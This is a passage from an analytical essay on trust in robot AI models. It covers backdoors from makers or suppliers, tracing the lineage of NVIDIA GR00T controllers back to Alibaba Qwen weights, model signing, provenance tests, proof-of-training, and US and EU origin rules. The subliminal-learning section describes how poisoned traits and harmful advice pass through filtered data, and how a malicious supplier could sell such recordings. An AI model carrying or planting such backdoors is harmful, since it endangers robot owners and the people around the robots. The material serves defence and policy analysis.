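
### Honest makers with unsafe models

An honest maker may also sell a backdoored robot because somebody else planted the backdoor, so the chance p has at least two parts. If one robot in a hundred had a backdoor from its maker and another one in a hundred had one from a supplier or intruder, p would be about 2%, and choosing a maker with perfect intentions would reduce it only to 1%. If Unitree's account of the Go1 is true, hackers with a stolen key were responsible for the misuse, and the company's good intentions would not have protected its customers.

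The argument holds despite this objection, because makers also differ in competence. A careful company can check its data suppliers, restrict access to the weights and protect its update server. But the objection does mean that buyers should give a maker's security practices as much weight as its ownership, since a friendly home government does not make up for poor security.

A more serious limitation is that honest makers cannot fully inspect their own models either. An honest maker is less likely to plant a backdoor, but honesty does not help it predict what its arm will do when a sleeve or a pink rag appears in the bin. Origin is therefore much better evidence about malice than about unexpected behaviour. Competent makers may test more, and liability gives them a reason to. But ordinary mistakes show up in trials, so a buyer worried about dropped parts will learn more from a few hundred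 varied trials in her own workshop than from the maker's name.

The usefulness of the maker's identity therefore depends on the danger in question.

| Danger | What matters about the maker | Other evidence a buyer can get |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor planted by the maker | Motive, legal pressure, fear of exposure | Weak tests for rare triggers |
| Backdoor planted by a supplier or intruder | Security practices | Audits, model hashes, records of data suppliers |
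| Unexpected behaviour | Quality and extent of testing | Trials and failure records |
| Unwanted data transmission | Business model, legal pressure | Network monitoring |

### What the robot does

*The Robot Is Not the Problem* (Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, June 2026) argues that exposure is determined by what a robot does, "not by who built it". A robot that patrols an electrical substation has to perceive its surroundings, so regardless of who made it, it may record the site's layout, the workers' movements and nearby wireless devices as well as the faults it is looking for. An American-made robot that runs a foreign-hosted model can leak the same information as a foreign-made one.

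The essay also gives an example of a domestic company misusing data, which buyers could not have predicted from the country of origin alone. According to a 2024 report in The New York Times, General Motors sent records of customers' braking, speeding and late-night driving to data brokers, which sold them to insurers. Drivers found out when their premiums rose or when they requested a report from one of the brokers.

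The objection is right about the size of the possible harm, but the maker can still affect its probability. How much that matters depends on the robot's job. Suppose, as a worst case, that every backdoor is eventually used. If a backdoor in a fenced arm could spoil at most $1,000 worth of parts, the expected loss is $20 at p = 2% and $1 at p = 0.1%, so origin hardly matters. If a backdoor in a hospital robot could cause $10 million of harm, the expected losses are $200,000 and $10,000, and the hospital has good reason to care who the maker is.

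The essay's proposed remedy also depends on the vendor. It advises operators to insist on contracts that give them ownership of everything a robot records and forbid the vendor to train other models on it without permission. Such a contract protects the operator only if the vendor honors it or a court can make the vendor pay. The essay warns that contract terms are only as good as the technical design behind them, and recommends robots that can process all their data on board. Onboard processing would reduce the need to trust the vendor with data, but it would not rule out a backdoor in the weights.

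### Britain's Huawei evaluation centre

A government can judge a vendor by how it builds its products rather than by its country. Britain did this with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. In November 2010, an evaluation centre opened in Banbury under an agreement between the company and the government. The centre belonged to Huawei, but its staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. From 2014, it was supervised by a board chaired by the head of Britain's cybersecurity agency, with a senior Huawei executive as deputy chair. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year.

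The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) records that the centre had 39 staff at the end of 2019 and completed 42 product evaluations and four studies of larger network installations that year. Its analysts had access to source code, and nobody has anything comparable for a neural network.

They still faced a version of Thompson's problem. They could learn about a network from source code only if they knew that the code matched the software installed there. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* describes the British agency's demand for repeatable builds, which would let the centre produce the installed software from the source code it held. Huawei could not yet show this routinely in 2018. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* noted progress on this, ten years after the centre opened.

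The most informative finding was about Huawei's competence. Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) summarises the board's view that Chinese state interference did not cause the defects, but that they were serious enough that the board could offer only "limited assurance" about long-term risks. Li and Soo also wrote in the South China Morning Post that the board had ruled out state interference. This conclusion covers only the defects the centre found, so it cannot exclude a well-hidden one that the centre missed. A year later, the board still saw "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and only limited progress. In 2021, it reported sustained progress on individual problems but no overall improvement in software quality during 2020.

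Examining the engineering produced knowledge that a country label could not have provided. It gave British network operators specific faults to manage and let the government distinguish careless programming from sabotage, at least for the faults it knew about. But the process needed about 40 specialists and the vendor's cooperation for a decade, and it still gave only limited assurance about one company. Origin also remained a political issue. The government changed its policy on Huawei in 2020, while officials were studying the effects of US sanctions, and then proposed a law with special rules for designated vendors.

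A similar centre for robots could probably find flaws like those in Unitree's Bluetooth software. It could also examine who can alter the weights, how a company selects its data suppliers, and how updates reach the robots. If the company cooperated, the centre could repeat the last round of training and compare the results. Its analysts would have no source code to read for the base model, so they would have to judge the developer largely by its people, records and procedures.

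## Tracing where a robot's model came from

A buyer who wants to judge a robot by its makers first has to find out who supplied the machine, the base model, the demonstrations, the last round of training and the updates. These suppliers can be in different countries, so calling a robot Chinese or American may correctly describe only one of them.

### The makers behind one humanoid

*GR00T N1.7 ApplePnP V1* (2026), from the US company NVIDIA, is the model card, or published description, of a learned controller that makes Unitree's G1 humanoid pick up an apple and put it down elsewhere. For the last round of training, NVIDIA used 402 demonstrations that people recorded by steering a G1 with a headset. The card does not name these people or the place where they worked.

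NVIDIA started this training from GR00T N1.7, its general robot model with 3 billion weights. Inside GR00T N1.7, a smaller NVIDIA model called Cosmos-Reason2-2B processes the images and the instruction. According to the apple card, this smaller model uses the architecture of Qwen3-VL, part of a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. An architecture is only the layout of a model's layers, so this doesn't show where the weights came from. The buyer has to open a second card, NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason2-2B*, to learn that NVIDIA took the weights of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct and trained them further.

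| Layer | Who is responsible | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Robot body and firmware | Unitree | China |
| Apple demonstrations | NVIDIA, with unnamed operators | Not stated |
| Last round of training | NVIDIA | United States |
| General robot model | NVIDIA | United States |
| Original language model | Alibaba | China |
| Updates | NVIDIA for the model, Unitree for the firmware | Both |

Someone who classifies this robot by its controller will call it American, but one layer deeper there are Chinese weights again.

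The training data is harder to trace. A user's copy of NVIDIA's card for GR00T N1.7 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face gives totals of 13 datasets and 21.6 million data points but does not name the datasets used to train the general model. Elsewhere, NVIDIA puts the training data at about 32,000 hours of real and 8,000 hours of simulated recordings. On the Cosmos-Reason2 card, NVIDIA answers "Yes" to whether there is provenance for all training datasets. But the card lists only data that NVIDIA added, so the answer presumably does not cover the data Alibaba used to train Qwen.

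GR00T 2 is harder to trace than the older version. Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*, introduced it on 9 November as a model "built on NVIDIA Cosmos", and NVIDIA repeated the phrase on 1 December. NVIDIA's licence for Cosmos-Reason2 requires anyone who distributes a product derived from a Cosmos model to use this phrase. A buyer cannot learn from the phrase what Cosmos itself was built on, which depends on the version. *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes three sizes. For the two larger ones, Nano and Super, NVIDIA started from Qwen3-VL weights. For the smallest, Edge, it largely followed a Qwen design but trained the language model from scratch. The design also includes a video encoder from Wan2.2, another Alibaba model.

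Docca does not identify the Cosmos model inside GR00T 2, so it is unclear whether the current version contains Qwen weights. The Chinese technology site Huxiu reports in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (2026) that NVIDIA planned to publish GR00T 2's weights and code in December. Outsiders could test the connection to Qwen if they had the weights.

### Who recorded the demonstrations

Huxiu reports that NVIDIA developed GR00T 2 using about 403,000 hours of video people filmed from their own point of view, 10,000 hours of demonstrations with hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of data from remotely steered robots. NVIDIA has published 100,000 hours of the first-person video, about a quarter. One person watching 2,000 hours a year would need 50 years to watch the published video.

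The demonstrations for a particular job are far easier to control. On 50 tasks that were new to the robot, GR00T 2 succeeded 40% of the time without demonstrations and 95% of the time after five demonstrations per task, which took less than three minutes of robot data. A hospital could record those five itself and be certain where they came from, but it would still depend on more than 400,000 hours of recordings by strangers.

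Developers take some of their recordings from shared collections, which differ in who may add to them. Thirteen institutions recorded DROID, one of the more tightly controlled collections, with the same type of robot arm. It contains about 76,000 demonstrations, or 350 hours, from 52 buildings. Open X-Embodiment pools 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories, and OpenVLA's developers trained on about 970,000 demonstrations from it. NVIDIA's *GR00T H N1.7*, a version for research on surgical robots, relies on a similar pool of 119 datasets from more than 50 institutions. Hugging Face is more open. Anyone with an account can upload robot recordings there, and SmolVLA's developers trained on community datasets from the site.

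Other groups may also handle a collection before it reaches the developer. NVIDIA's card for one variant of GR00T N1.7 links to a copy of BridgeData V2, a set of 60,096 recordings. Another group made that copy by converting the set to a different file format, and could have altered the recordings.

Companies also buy demonstrations. Fenkell estimates that China "owns roughly 90%" of the commercially available robot-data industry. This is an internal figure from Scale AI, which sells such data, and he gave no method for it. The 90% could refer to sales, hours or firms. It also leaves out free collections such as DROID and whatever robot makers record themselves, so it does not mean that 90% of what robots learn from is Chinese.

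Fenkell's explanation for the lead is plausible even if the figure is wrong. He describes seven Chinese data-labelling centres, tax credits, and warehouses where robots work up to 17 hours a day solely to produce recordings, at a cost 60% lower than US companies can match. He also warns of poisoned data and backdoors. Poisoning experiments support the general concern, but the article he cites on backdoors is about a robot vacuum cleaner from the drone maker DJI.

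### What a signature proves

Suppose the buyer downloads the apple controller and wants to be sure that the files came from NVIDIA. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of OpenSSF Model Signing, a tool for checking this. The publisher uses the tool to calculate a hash of every file and sign the list of hashes with a secret key. The buyer then recalculates the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if a single weight has changed or if somebody without the secret key signed the list.

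Hashing a model's files takes little computing power because the computer only has to read them, not run the model. At two bytes per weight, GR00T N1.7 takes up about 6 gigabytes, which an ordinary computer can hash in less than a minute. The method works the same way for much larger models.

A valid signature shows who signed the model's files and that nobody has changed them since. It is not evidence that the model is harmless, because a maker can sign a backdoored model, knowingly or not. If a robot maker trains a signed model further, the old signature does not match the new weights. To preserve the record of where the model came from, each company would have to sign its own version together with the hash of the version it received.

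Signatures are most useful for updates. *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a guest commentary by Melina Beykou for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the Shai-Hulud attack of 2025. Attackers compromised a handful of widely used code packages, and routine updates carried the malicious versions into as many as 25,000 projects. A signature stops this kind of attack only if the attackers cannot sign as the publisher.

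Robots can have the same weakness. At least one customised version of GR00T N1.7 downloads the Cosmos-Reason2 weights again whenever it loads, so the operator needs to check them each time, not only at purchase.

### Lists of declared parts

A software bill of materials is an inventory of all the components in a program. According to RUSI, buyers who can see the components can find out sooner whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. The two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets. For the apple controller, the list would run from the finished model through GR00T N1.7 and Cosmos-Reason2 to Qwen3-VL, with a version, hash and licence for each, and would name the datasets. If somebody found a backdoor in Qwen3-VL-2B, an owner with this list could tell within minutes that her robot needed attention.

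The list takes little work to write if each supplier passes on its own, and its length depends on the number of parts, not the number of weights. But the suppliers decide what goes into it. A dishonest maker could leave out a dataset or describe a purchased base model as its own, and the list would look just as complete. RUSI points out that customers often lack the contractual leverage to insist on better information, while each supplier can reasonably argue that it is only one of many in the supply chain.

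Lists also contain honest mistakes. The copied card for GR00T N1.7 describes one variant as trained on a dataset called Fractal, but the link and summary below it are for BridgeData V2. The apple controller's card lists T5, a Google model, as the text processor. This is hard to reconcile with a Qwen-based backbone and may be left over from an earlier version. The apple controller's Hugging Face entry names only GR00T N1.7 as its base model, so the buyer has to trace the chain to Alibaba herself.

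### Testing whether one model derives from another

Statistical tests can check a model's declared ancestry and sometimes uncover undeclared ancestry. A model usually keeps many of its output patterns when a developer trains it further. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena used this in their 2025 paper *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*. They gave the same prompts to a suspect model and its possible parent, measured how often the two agreed on the next word, and compared this with the agreement between models known to be unrelated. They tried the test on more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion weights. It found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were in fact derived. The test needs only a few thousand answers and no access to the weights.

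With the weights, the evidence can be much stronger. *Independence Tests for Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, relies on the fact that the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. If an engineer swaps neurons 17 and 45 together with all their connections, the network computes exactly the same outputs. Suppose two developers trained models A and B independently. Neuron 17 in A then has no special connection to neuron 17 in B, so A should resemble B no more closely than a shuffled copy of A does. The tester makes T shuffled copies and compares each with B. If A resembles B more than every copy does, the probability of this happening by chance is

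p = 1/(T + 1).

With 99 copies, that is 1%. Shuffling and comparing weights takes far less computing than training. The researchers applied such tests to all 210 pairs among 21 open models and correctly identified every related pair. They also developed a second test for models whose weights somebody has deliberately rearranged. This test can locate the parts that two models share, which would suit a robot model, since only one part of it may come from Qwen. However, the experiments covered language models, not VLAs.

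A dishonest maker could still train a new network from scratch to imitate the answers of another company's model. The new network would copy the model's behaviour but none of its weights, so a comparison of the weights would correctly show that they are unrelated. When a comparison does show that two models are related, it usually doesn't show which came first, and it is no evidence that either contains a backdoor.

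### Repeating parts of the training

Proof-of-training schemes aim to verify that a particular set of data and code produced a model's weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes one such scheme. The developer gives the verifier a transcript containing the data in the order it was used, the code, the settings and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. The verifier picks some of the intervals, repeats the training from the checkpoint at the start of each, and checks whether it leads to the next one.

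NVIDIA's model card for GR00T N1.7 bases its energy calculation on 256 processors running for 120 hours, or 30,720 processor-hours. At an assumed $5 per processor-hour, repeating the whole training run would cost about $154,000, and repeating 5 of 100 training intervals would cost about $7,700. The cheaper check works well against widespread cheating. If the developer secretly used other data in half of the intervals, a random sample of five would include at least one affected interval 97% of the time. But the check would have only a 5% chance of catching a few poisoned demonstrations added in a single interval.

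Choi and colleagues therefore added a test that covers every interval without repeating the training. Models briefly remember what they have just seen, so their error falls more on recent examples than on unseen ones. Let L(d, W) be the error of weights W on example d. The verifier computes

[L(d, Wᵢ₋₁) − L(d, Wᵢ)] − the average of the same difference for unseen examples.

If this value is clearly positive for the examples listed in interval i, the developer probably did use them then. The method can reveal that a developer left out data it claims to have used. It is less useful for detecting undeclared additions, because the verifier cannot compute the error on examples she has never received. The largest language models in the experiments had about a billion weights, a third as many as GR00T N1.7.

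Rounding differences between processors are an obstacle here too. Tolerating them leaves room for forgery, and researchers have exploited this to forge transcripts for an earlier scheme. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, from 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh removed the differences by calculating more precisely than necessary and recording how the first machine rounded values that could have gone either way. Three types of NVIDIA processor then produced identical weights for a language model with 117 million weights and an image model with 23 million.

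All of this requires the developer to show its data to the verifier. Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid that, because they let the verifier check a calculation without seeing what went into it. Abbaszadeh and colleagues built such a proof for training in 2024. For an image model with 10 million weights, each training step of 16 examples took 15 minutes to prove. GR00T N1.7 has 300 times as many weights. If the time grew in proportion, one step would take 75 hours, and the 2,000 steps in NVIDIA's example of further training would take 17 years.

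Even a perfect proof covers only the training that the transcript describes. NVIDIA's transcript for Cosmos-Reason2 would begin with Alibaba's finished weights, and only Alibaba could supply a transcript of the earlier training. The proof also would not reveal poisoned demonstrations in the declared data, and neither would repeating the training.

### Traits that pass through clean data

Inspecting every example on the list may not be enough to close this last gap, as Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out every answer that contained anything other than numbers in the expected format, then trained a second copy of the original model on the remaining answers, none of which mentioned owls. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training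 and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

Harmful traits passed on in the same way. The researchers trained a model on insecure code, which also made it give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. They then had it write lists of numbers and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A copy of the original model trained on the filtered lists gave harmful answers to almost 10% of neutral questions, while the original model gave none.

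The effect depended on a common ancestor. It generally disappeared when the two models came from different base models, and the mathematics explains why. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and the first has since moved away from them by a small amount Δ. Its output for some input then changes by about JΔ, where J describes how strongly each weight affects each output. Training the second model to copy this output shifts its weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number. Multiplying this shift by Δ shows whether the second model is following the first:

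Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0.

A square cannot be negative, so to this approximation the second model never moves away from the first, whatever the input. If the second model starts from different weights, it has a different J, and the argument fails.

These experiments did not involve training robots, and movements recorded from a person's hands do not come from a model. But robot developers increasingly use generated data, and many start from the same few base models. *Cosmos 3* presents its models as both generators of robot training data and starting points for robot controllers. If a developer generated data with one copy of a model and built a controller from another, the two would have the common ancestor that the effect requires. A malicious supplier could also train a copy of a popular open model to misbehave and sell the harmless-looking recordings it generates.

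A reviewer could watch all of those recordings and find nothing wrong. She would be more likely to notice the danger if the bill of materials recorded which model generated the data and which base model that model came from. The supplier may be the only one who knows these two facts.

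## Laws that judge robots by origin

Tracing the ancestry of a single robot model takes specialists and often the cooperation of several companies, but import officials need a test they can apply to thousands of products. On 28 July 2026, the United States adopted one based on where a robot's hardware comes from. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates equipment that emits radio signals, added foreign-produced mobile robots to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security.

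### From a security finding to a sales ban

On 27 July, a group of agencies with national security expertise, convened by the White House, sent the FCC a National Security Determination, which concluded that foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" pose unacceptable risks. A law on secure communications networks then obliged the FCC to list the robots. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), the commission cannot add anything to the list on its own initiative.

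Under existing rules, most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States, and equipment on the Covered List cannot get it. A company therefore cannot legally sell a new foreign-produced humanoid, four-legged robot or warehouse robot there without an exemption.

The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) quotes two risks from the determination: dependence on foreign robots could disrupt the economy and national security, and weak cybersecurity could endanger critical infrastructure and the people who rely on it. According to the determination, hostile actors could use the robots' data to spy on Americans, or could "remotely commandeer the robots".

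Part of the evidence was a vulnerability that exposed camera feeds and maps of home interiors from thousands of household robots in 2026, according to the law firm Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). Another law firm, K&L Gates (2026), gives the reported number as up to 7,000. The vulnerability is good evidence that household robots can be insecure, but not that anyone has tampered with a robot's model.

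The FCC's Covered List originally named companies, with Huawei and ZTE among the first in March 2021. Since December 2025, the FCC has also listed whole categories of products by place of production, starting with drones and consumer routers. Britain spent a decade studying how Huawei built its products, but under the new entries a robot maker's engineering matters only if the company applies for an exemption.

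The listing applies only to new robot models. Shops may still import and sell models that the FCC has already authorised, and owners may keep using them. Companies may also import small batches of unauthorised prototypes for development and testing if they do not market or sell them (Skadden, 2026). The listing does not restrict purchases by the federal government either, which is surprising for a national security measure.

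### Which robots count as foreign

The listing covers only robots that meet the definition of an advanced robotic device. Such a robot must move on the ground, operate at a distance from its human operator and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any dock. It must also have a sensor, a data connection of at least 200 kilobits per second and software that controls it. According to Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, the definition includes "AI or machine-learning model weights", which may run on the robot or on a remote computer.

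The exclusions include drones, rail vehicles, connected cars and regulated medical devices. Pillsbury adds that stationary robots for industrial or medical use are exempt. The bin-to-tray arm is bolted to the floor, so it would be exempt wherever its maker built it. The same arm on a wheeled base could fall under the listing.

The robot must also be "foreign-produced", which here means it does not qualify as a domestic product under the Buy American rules for government purchases. To qualify, a robot must be manufactured in the United States, and domestic components must make up more than 65% of the cost of all its components. This threshold applies to items delivered through 2028 and rises to 75% in 2029.

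Suppose the components of a US-assembled humanoid cost $20,000, including $6,000 for imported motors. The domestic share is

(20,000 − 6,000)/20,000 = 70%.

The robot passes until the end of 2028 but fails from 2029 unless its maker replaces more than $1,000 worth of imported parts with American ones.

The test treats German or Japanese motors the same as Chinese ones. Sidley warns manufacturers not to confuse it with the corresponding defence purchasing rule, which gives credit for components from certain allied countries. Ownership doesn't matter either. Shenzhen Picea Robotics bought iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, in January 2026, but The Gadgeteer (2026) points out that the purchase alone does not make a Roomba foreign-produced. The US company Matic assembles its robot vacuums in California but does not reach the 65% threshold, according to Techlicious.

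The component test may have a large exception. *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* (James, 2026) notes that the purchasing rules waive the test for commercial off-the-shelf items, which are ordinary products sold unchanged to the public. If this waiver also applied to the Covered List, a household robot assembled in the United States could qualify even if nearly all its parts were foreign. Matic later appeared among the exempted companies, which suggests it did not want to rely on this reading.

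### Two robots with opposite origins

Suppose one company assembles a humanoid in Ohio, mostly from American parts, and runs it on a VLA trained by a Chinese company. A second company builds a humanoid in Germany and runs it on a VLA trained in California.

| | Ohio humanoid | German humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Place of assembly | United States | Germany |
| US share of component cost | 70% | 10% |
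| Controller trained in | China | United States |
| FCC authorisation in 2026 | Possible | Only after approval by the Department of War |

The listing covers the German humanoid but not the Ohio one. The definition mentions weights only to describe what kind of machine counts as an advanced robotic device, so who trained them doesn't affect whether the robot is foreign-produced. The Ohio company could launch its robot with an American controller and switch to a Chinese one a year later, and the robot still wouldn't count as foreign-produced.

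This result is backwards for someone worried that a Chinese company might plant a backdoor during training. NVIDIA, an American company, trained an apple-picking controller for the G1, a robot from the Chinese company Unitree. If Unitree built a new version of the G1 in China, the listing would cover it no matter who trained its controller.

Where the hardware comes from can still affect how a robot behaves, because the company that builds a robot usually writes its firmware. A hostile hardware maker could therefore misuse a robot even if its model has no backdoor. But a trustworthy hardware maker can only partly protect the owner from a backdoored model.

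The FCC can also restrict a robot because of a single part. Since 13 October 2026, it has refused authorisation to some devices with logic-bearing components, such as processors, from companies on the Covered List. *Covered List Roundup* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that the FCC has already stopped the sale of two products containing components from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon. This rule applies to hardware components, and Alibaba is not on the July list, so using Alibaba's Qwen weights would not bring a US-built robot under it.

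### Updates to robots already on sale

Since December 2025, FCC rules have excluded listed equipment from the simplified procedures that manufacturers use to modify authorised products. Without an exception, the makers of listed robots could not have fixed security flaws even in robots that Americans already owned.

On the day of the listing, the FCC issued its *Waiver of Prohibitions on Certain Class I and Class II Permissive Changes* (2026). Until at least 1 January 2029, the waiver lets robots authorised before 28 July receive software and firmware updates that reduce harm to consumers. These include all updates that keep the devices working, such as those that repair vulnerabilities. The waiver does not mention model weights, so it is unclear whether it covers a retrained controller that gives the robot new skills.

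The waiver is sensible, but it allows updates, which are the easiest way for a hostile maker to change a robot's behaviour. Blocking them would have been worse for many owners, because a flaw like the one in Unitree's Bluetooth software would have gone unfixed. Neither choice gives owners a way to check what an update does.

Hardware changes need separate permission. Within three months, a rule meant to protect American industry had threatened a strategically important American factory. *Intel requests FCC waiver from US foreign robot ban* (Hess, 2026) reports that Intel feared its robots would not receive equipment updates, which could hinder US chip production. On 22 October, the FCC granted Intel a one-year waiver to avoid disrupting supplies to its customers (Reuters, *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices*, 2026). This appears to be the decision that *Covered List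 Roundup* describes as the first to allow hardware changes to an already authorised robot.

### What makers must disclose to get an exemption

The maker of a foreign-produced robot can apply to the Department of War for conditional approval, which removes a particular robot or class of robots from the Covered List. The maker must apply by 1 January 2028. Makers of drones, routers and power inverters can also apply to the Department of Homeland Security, but robot makers can't.

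Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) explains that applicants must disclose who owns the company, what parts the robot contains and where those parts come from. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, also lists investors, the design of the software and firmware, and cybersecurity controls. Applicants must also state the country of origin of the robot's design and onboard software. The Department can therefore consider where a controller came from, but only if the robot has already failed the hardware test. The Ohio humanoid would not need to apply.

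Much of the application concerns factories. According to Sidley, a company must say how many people it will hire in the United States, how many square feet of manufacturing space it will add, and how much it will invest. An executive must certify the application, and the company then reports its progress every quarter. If it breaks its commitments, it can lose the approval and the right to apply again.

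The first approvals came on 9 September 2026, when the FCC announced exemptions for routers and robots (*Conditional Approval and Exemption of Certain Routers and Advanced Robotic Devices*, 2026). The robots were four lawn mowers from the Swedish company Husqvarna (Vacuum Wars, *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots*, 2026). By 30 October, 13 robot makers had received approvals, according to Schock's *US-Saugroboter-Bann* (2026). Schock relies on another German website and found no FCC document to confirm the individual brands. Most of the 13 make industrial or logistics robots. Matic was the only maker of robot vacuums, and the large Chinese brands Roborock, Dreame and Ecovacs were missing. There is no public information on whether these three applied, so their absence does not show that the Department rejected them.

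### Security and protectionism

Supporters of the listing argue that it is easier to keep a risky product out than to remove it later. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, says the government has acted before foreign robots become as deeply embedded in homes and factories as foreign equipment did in telephone networks. This is a reasonable argument for acting before the evidence is complete. The origin test is also easy to apply, because an official can check invoices for components much faster than a laboratory can investigate a neural network.

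The listing is better suited to the first of its two stated risks, a cutoff of foreign supplies, than to the second, cybersecurity. A country whose robots contain mostly domestic parts is less exposed if a foreign government stops exports. The domestic share of component costs is only a rough measure of this exposure, because an imported chip that accounts for 1% of the cost could still halt production. The same percentage is poor evidence about cybersecurity, because replacing Chinese motors with American ones would not fix a badly protected server or remove a trigger from the controller's weights.

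The FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, had made a similar case about Chinese industrial robots, warning of dependence and security vulnerabilities. It urged the Commerce Department to examine the robots closely because the US defence industry will rely increasingly on automation. Many of these machines are fixed in place, so the Covered List leaves them out. They come under a separate Commerce Department investigation of robot and machinery imports, to which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also submitted comments.

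Critics can reply that the listing's real purpose is to shield American companies from competition. China's foreign ministry made a similar accusation in 2024, when the United States proposed restrictions on Chinese technology in cars. It accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security to discriminate against Chinese companies. The robot listing applies to every foreign country, although Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* says it is "widely understood to target technology produced in China".

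The details of the listing give this accusation some support. Concern about spying alone would give little reason to count a German motor against a robot, or to ask how many square feet of factory its maker will build. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the listing, also describes it as industrial policy and welcomes the "protected commercial market" it creates. The effect on trade could be large. James reports that Chinese exports of civilian drones to the United States fell by 60% to 70% year over year after the FCC listed drones from the Chinese maker DJI.

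Still, a rule can protect both an industry and national security. More domestic production reduces dependence on foreign suppliers, and a maker with a factory in the United States has assets under the jurisdiction of American courts. These benefits make the factory requirements easier to defend, but they are not evidence that the approved robots have safer models.

The objection that nobody examines the model is harder to answer. A US-built robot can avoid the listing without anyone asking about its training, and Sidley's account of the approval process mentions no requirement to submit weights, training data or test results. The FCC does require laboratory tests before authorisation, but these mainly concern radio emissions. Schock reports that from December 2028 the laboratories must be in the United States or partner countries, which will exclude those in China. Wherever they take place,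 radio tests won't show how a robot reacts to seeing a yellow glove.

No available method can show that a model is free of backdoors with rare triggers, so defenders of the listing can say that an examination would achieve little. But officials could still look for known flaws, check who can change the weights, and require records of the earlier models the model was derived from. The listing requires none of this from a maker that meets the hardware test.

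### Rules that consider who wrote the software

The US rule on connected vehicles, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, addresses concerns about software more directly. It restricts certain software and connectivity hardware from companies with links to China or Russia. The software restrictions begin with model year 2027 and the hardware restrictions with model year 2030, whereas the robot listing took effect immediately.

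A similar rule for robots could reverse the result for the two humanoids. The Ohio robot would be restricted because of its Chinese-trained controller, and the German robot with its Californian controller could go on sale. This rule would fit the argument from origin better, because it would depend on who could influence the software and which government could pressure them.

It would also be harder to apply. NVIDIA trained the apple controller, but part of it is derived from Alibaba's Qwen weights, so officials would have to decide how much of a model must come from Chinese weights before it counts as Chinese. They would also rely heavily on makers' declarations, as the car rule does. A statistical comparison of weights could confirm a suspected link to a published model but could not rule out a link to an unpublished one.

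Congress has considered narrower restrictions on robots than the FCC's listing, which treats German and Chinese humanoids alike. Section 163 of H.R. 8800, the House version of the annual defence bill, targets humanoids from foreign adversaries (Cleary Trade Watch, 2026). In August 2026 it was still a proposal, and the House and Senate have to agree on the same text before it can become law.

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report that deals directly with models. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026), they call American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American open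 models. These recommendations have no legal force.

If Congress followed this advice, it would have to decide whether to ban only models released by Chinese companies or also models derived from them, such as NVIDIA's controller. The broader ban would be much more disruptive, because so many developers build on the same few open models.

### The European approach

European law mostly applies the same safety requirements to a robot wherever its maker is based. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, adds a requirement based on how the robot works. Rather than leaving certification to the manufacturer, it requires an independent body to assess any safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and any machine with such a system built in.

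This provision comes closer to requiring an examination of the model than the Covered List does, but only for models that perform a safety function. An AI system that detects people and makes a robot stop could need an independent assessment. The VLA in the bin-to-tray arm would not need one under this provision if an ordinary light barrier provided the protection. People could disagree about whether "self-evolving" covers a network that learned from data during development but whose weights no longer change.

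The Cyber Resilience Act covers connected products more broadly. Manufacturers must assess cybersecurity risks, provide security updates for a defined period and keep a software bill of materials. Since 11 September 2026, they have also had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most of the other obligations apply from 11 December 2027. These rules address the kind of poor security that researchers found in Unitree's robots, and they apply equally to European companies. They do not require manufacturers to show that a neural network has no backdoor.

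In January 2026, the European Commission proposed changes to the EU's Cybersecurity Act that would allow restrictions on high-risk suppliers from countries that raise cybersecurity concerns. The restrictions would apply to critical sectors, and the European Parliament and the member states must agree on the proposal before it takes effect. Buyers outside those sectors could still choose a robot from such a supplier if it met the ordinary requirements.
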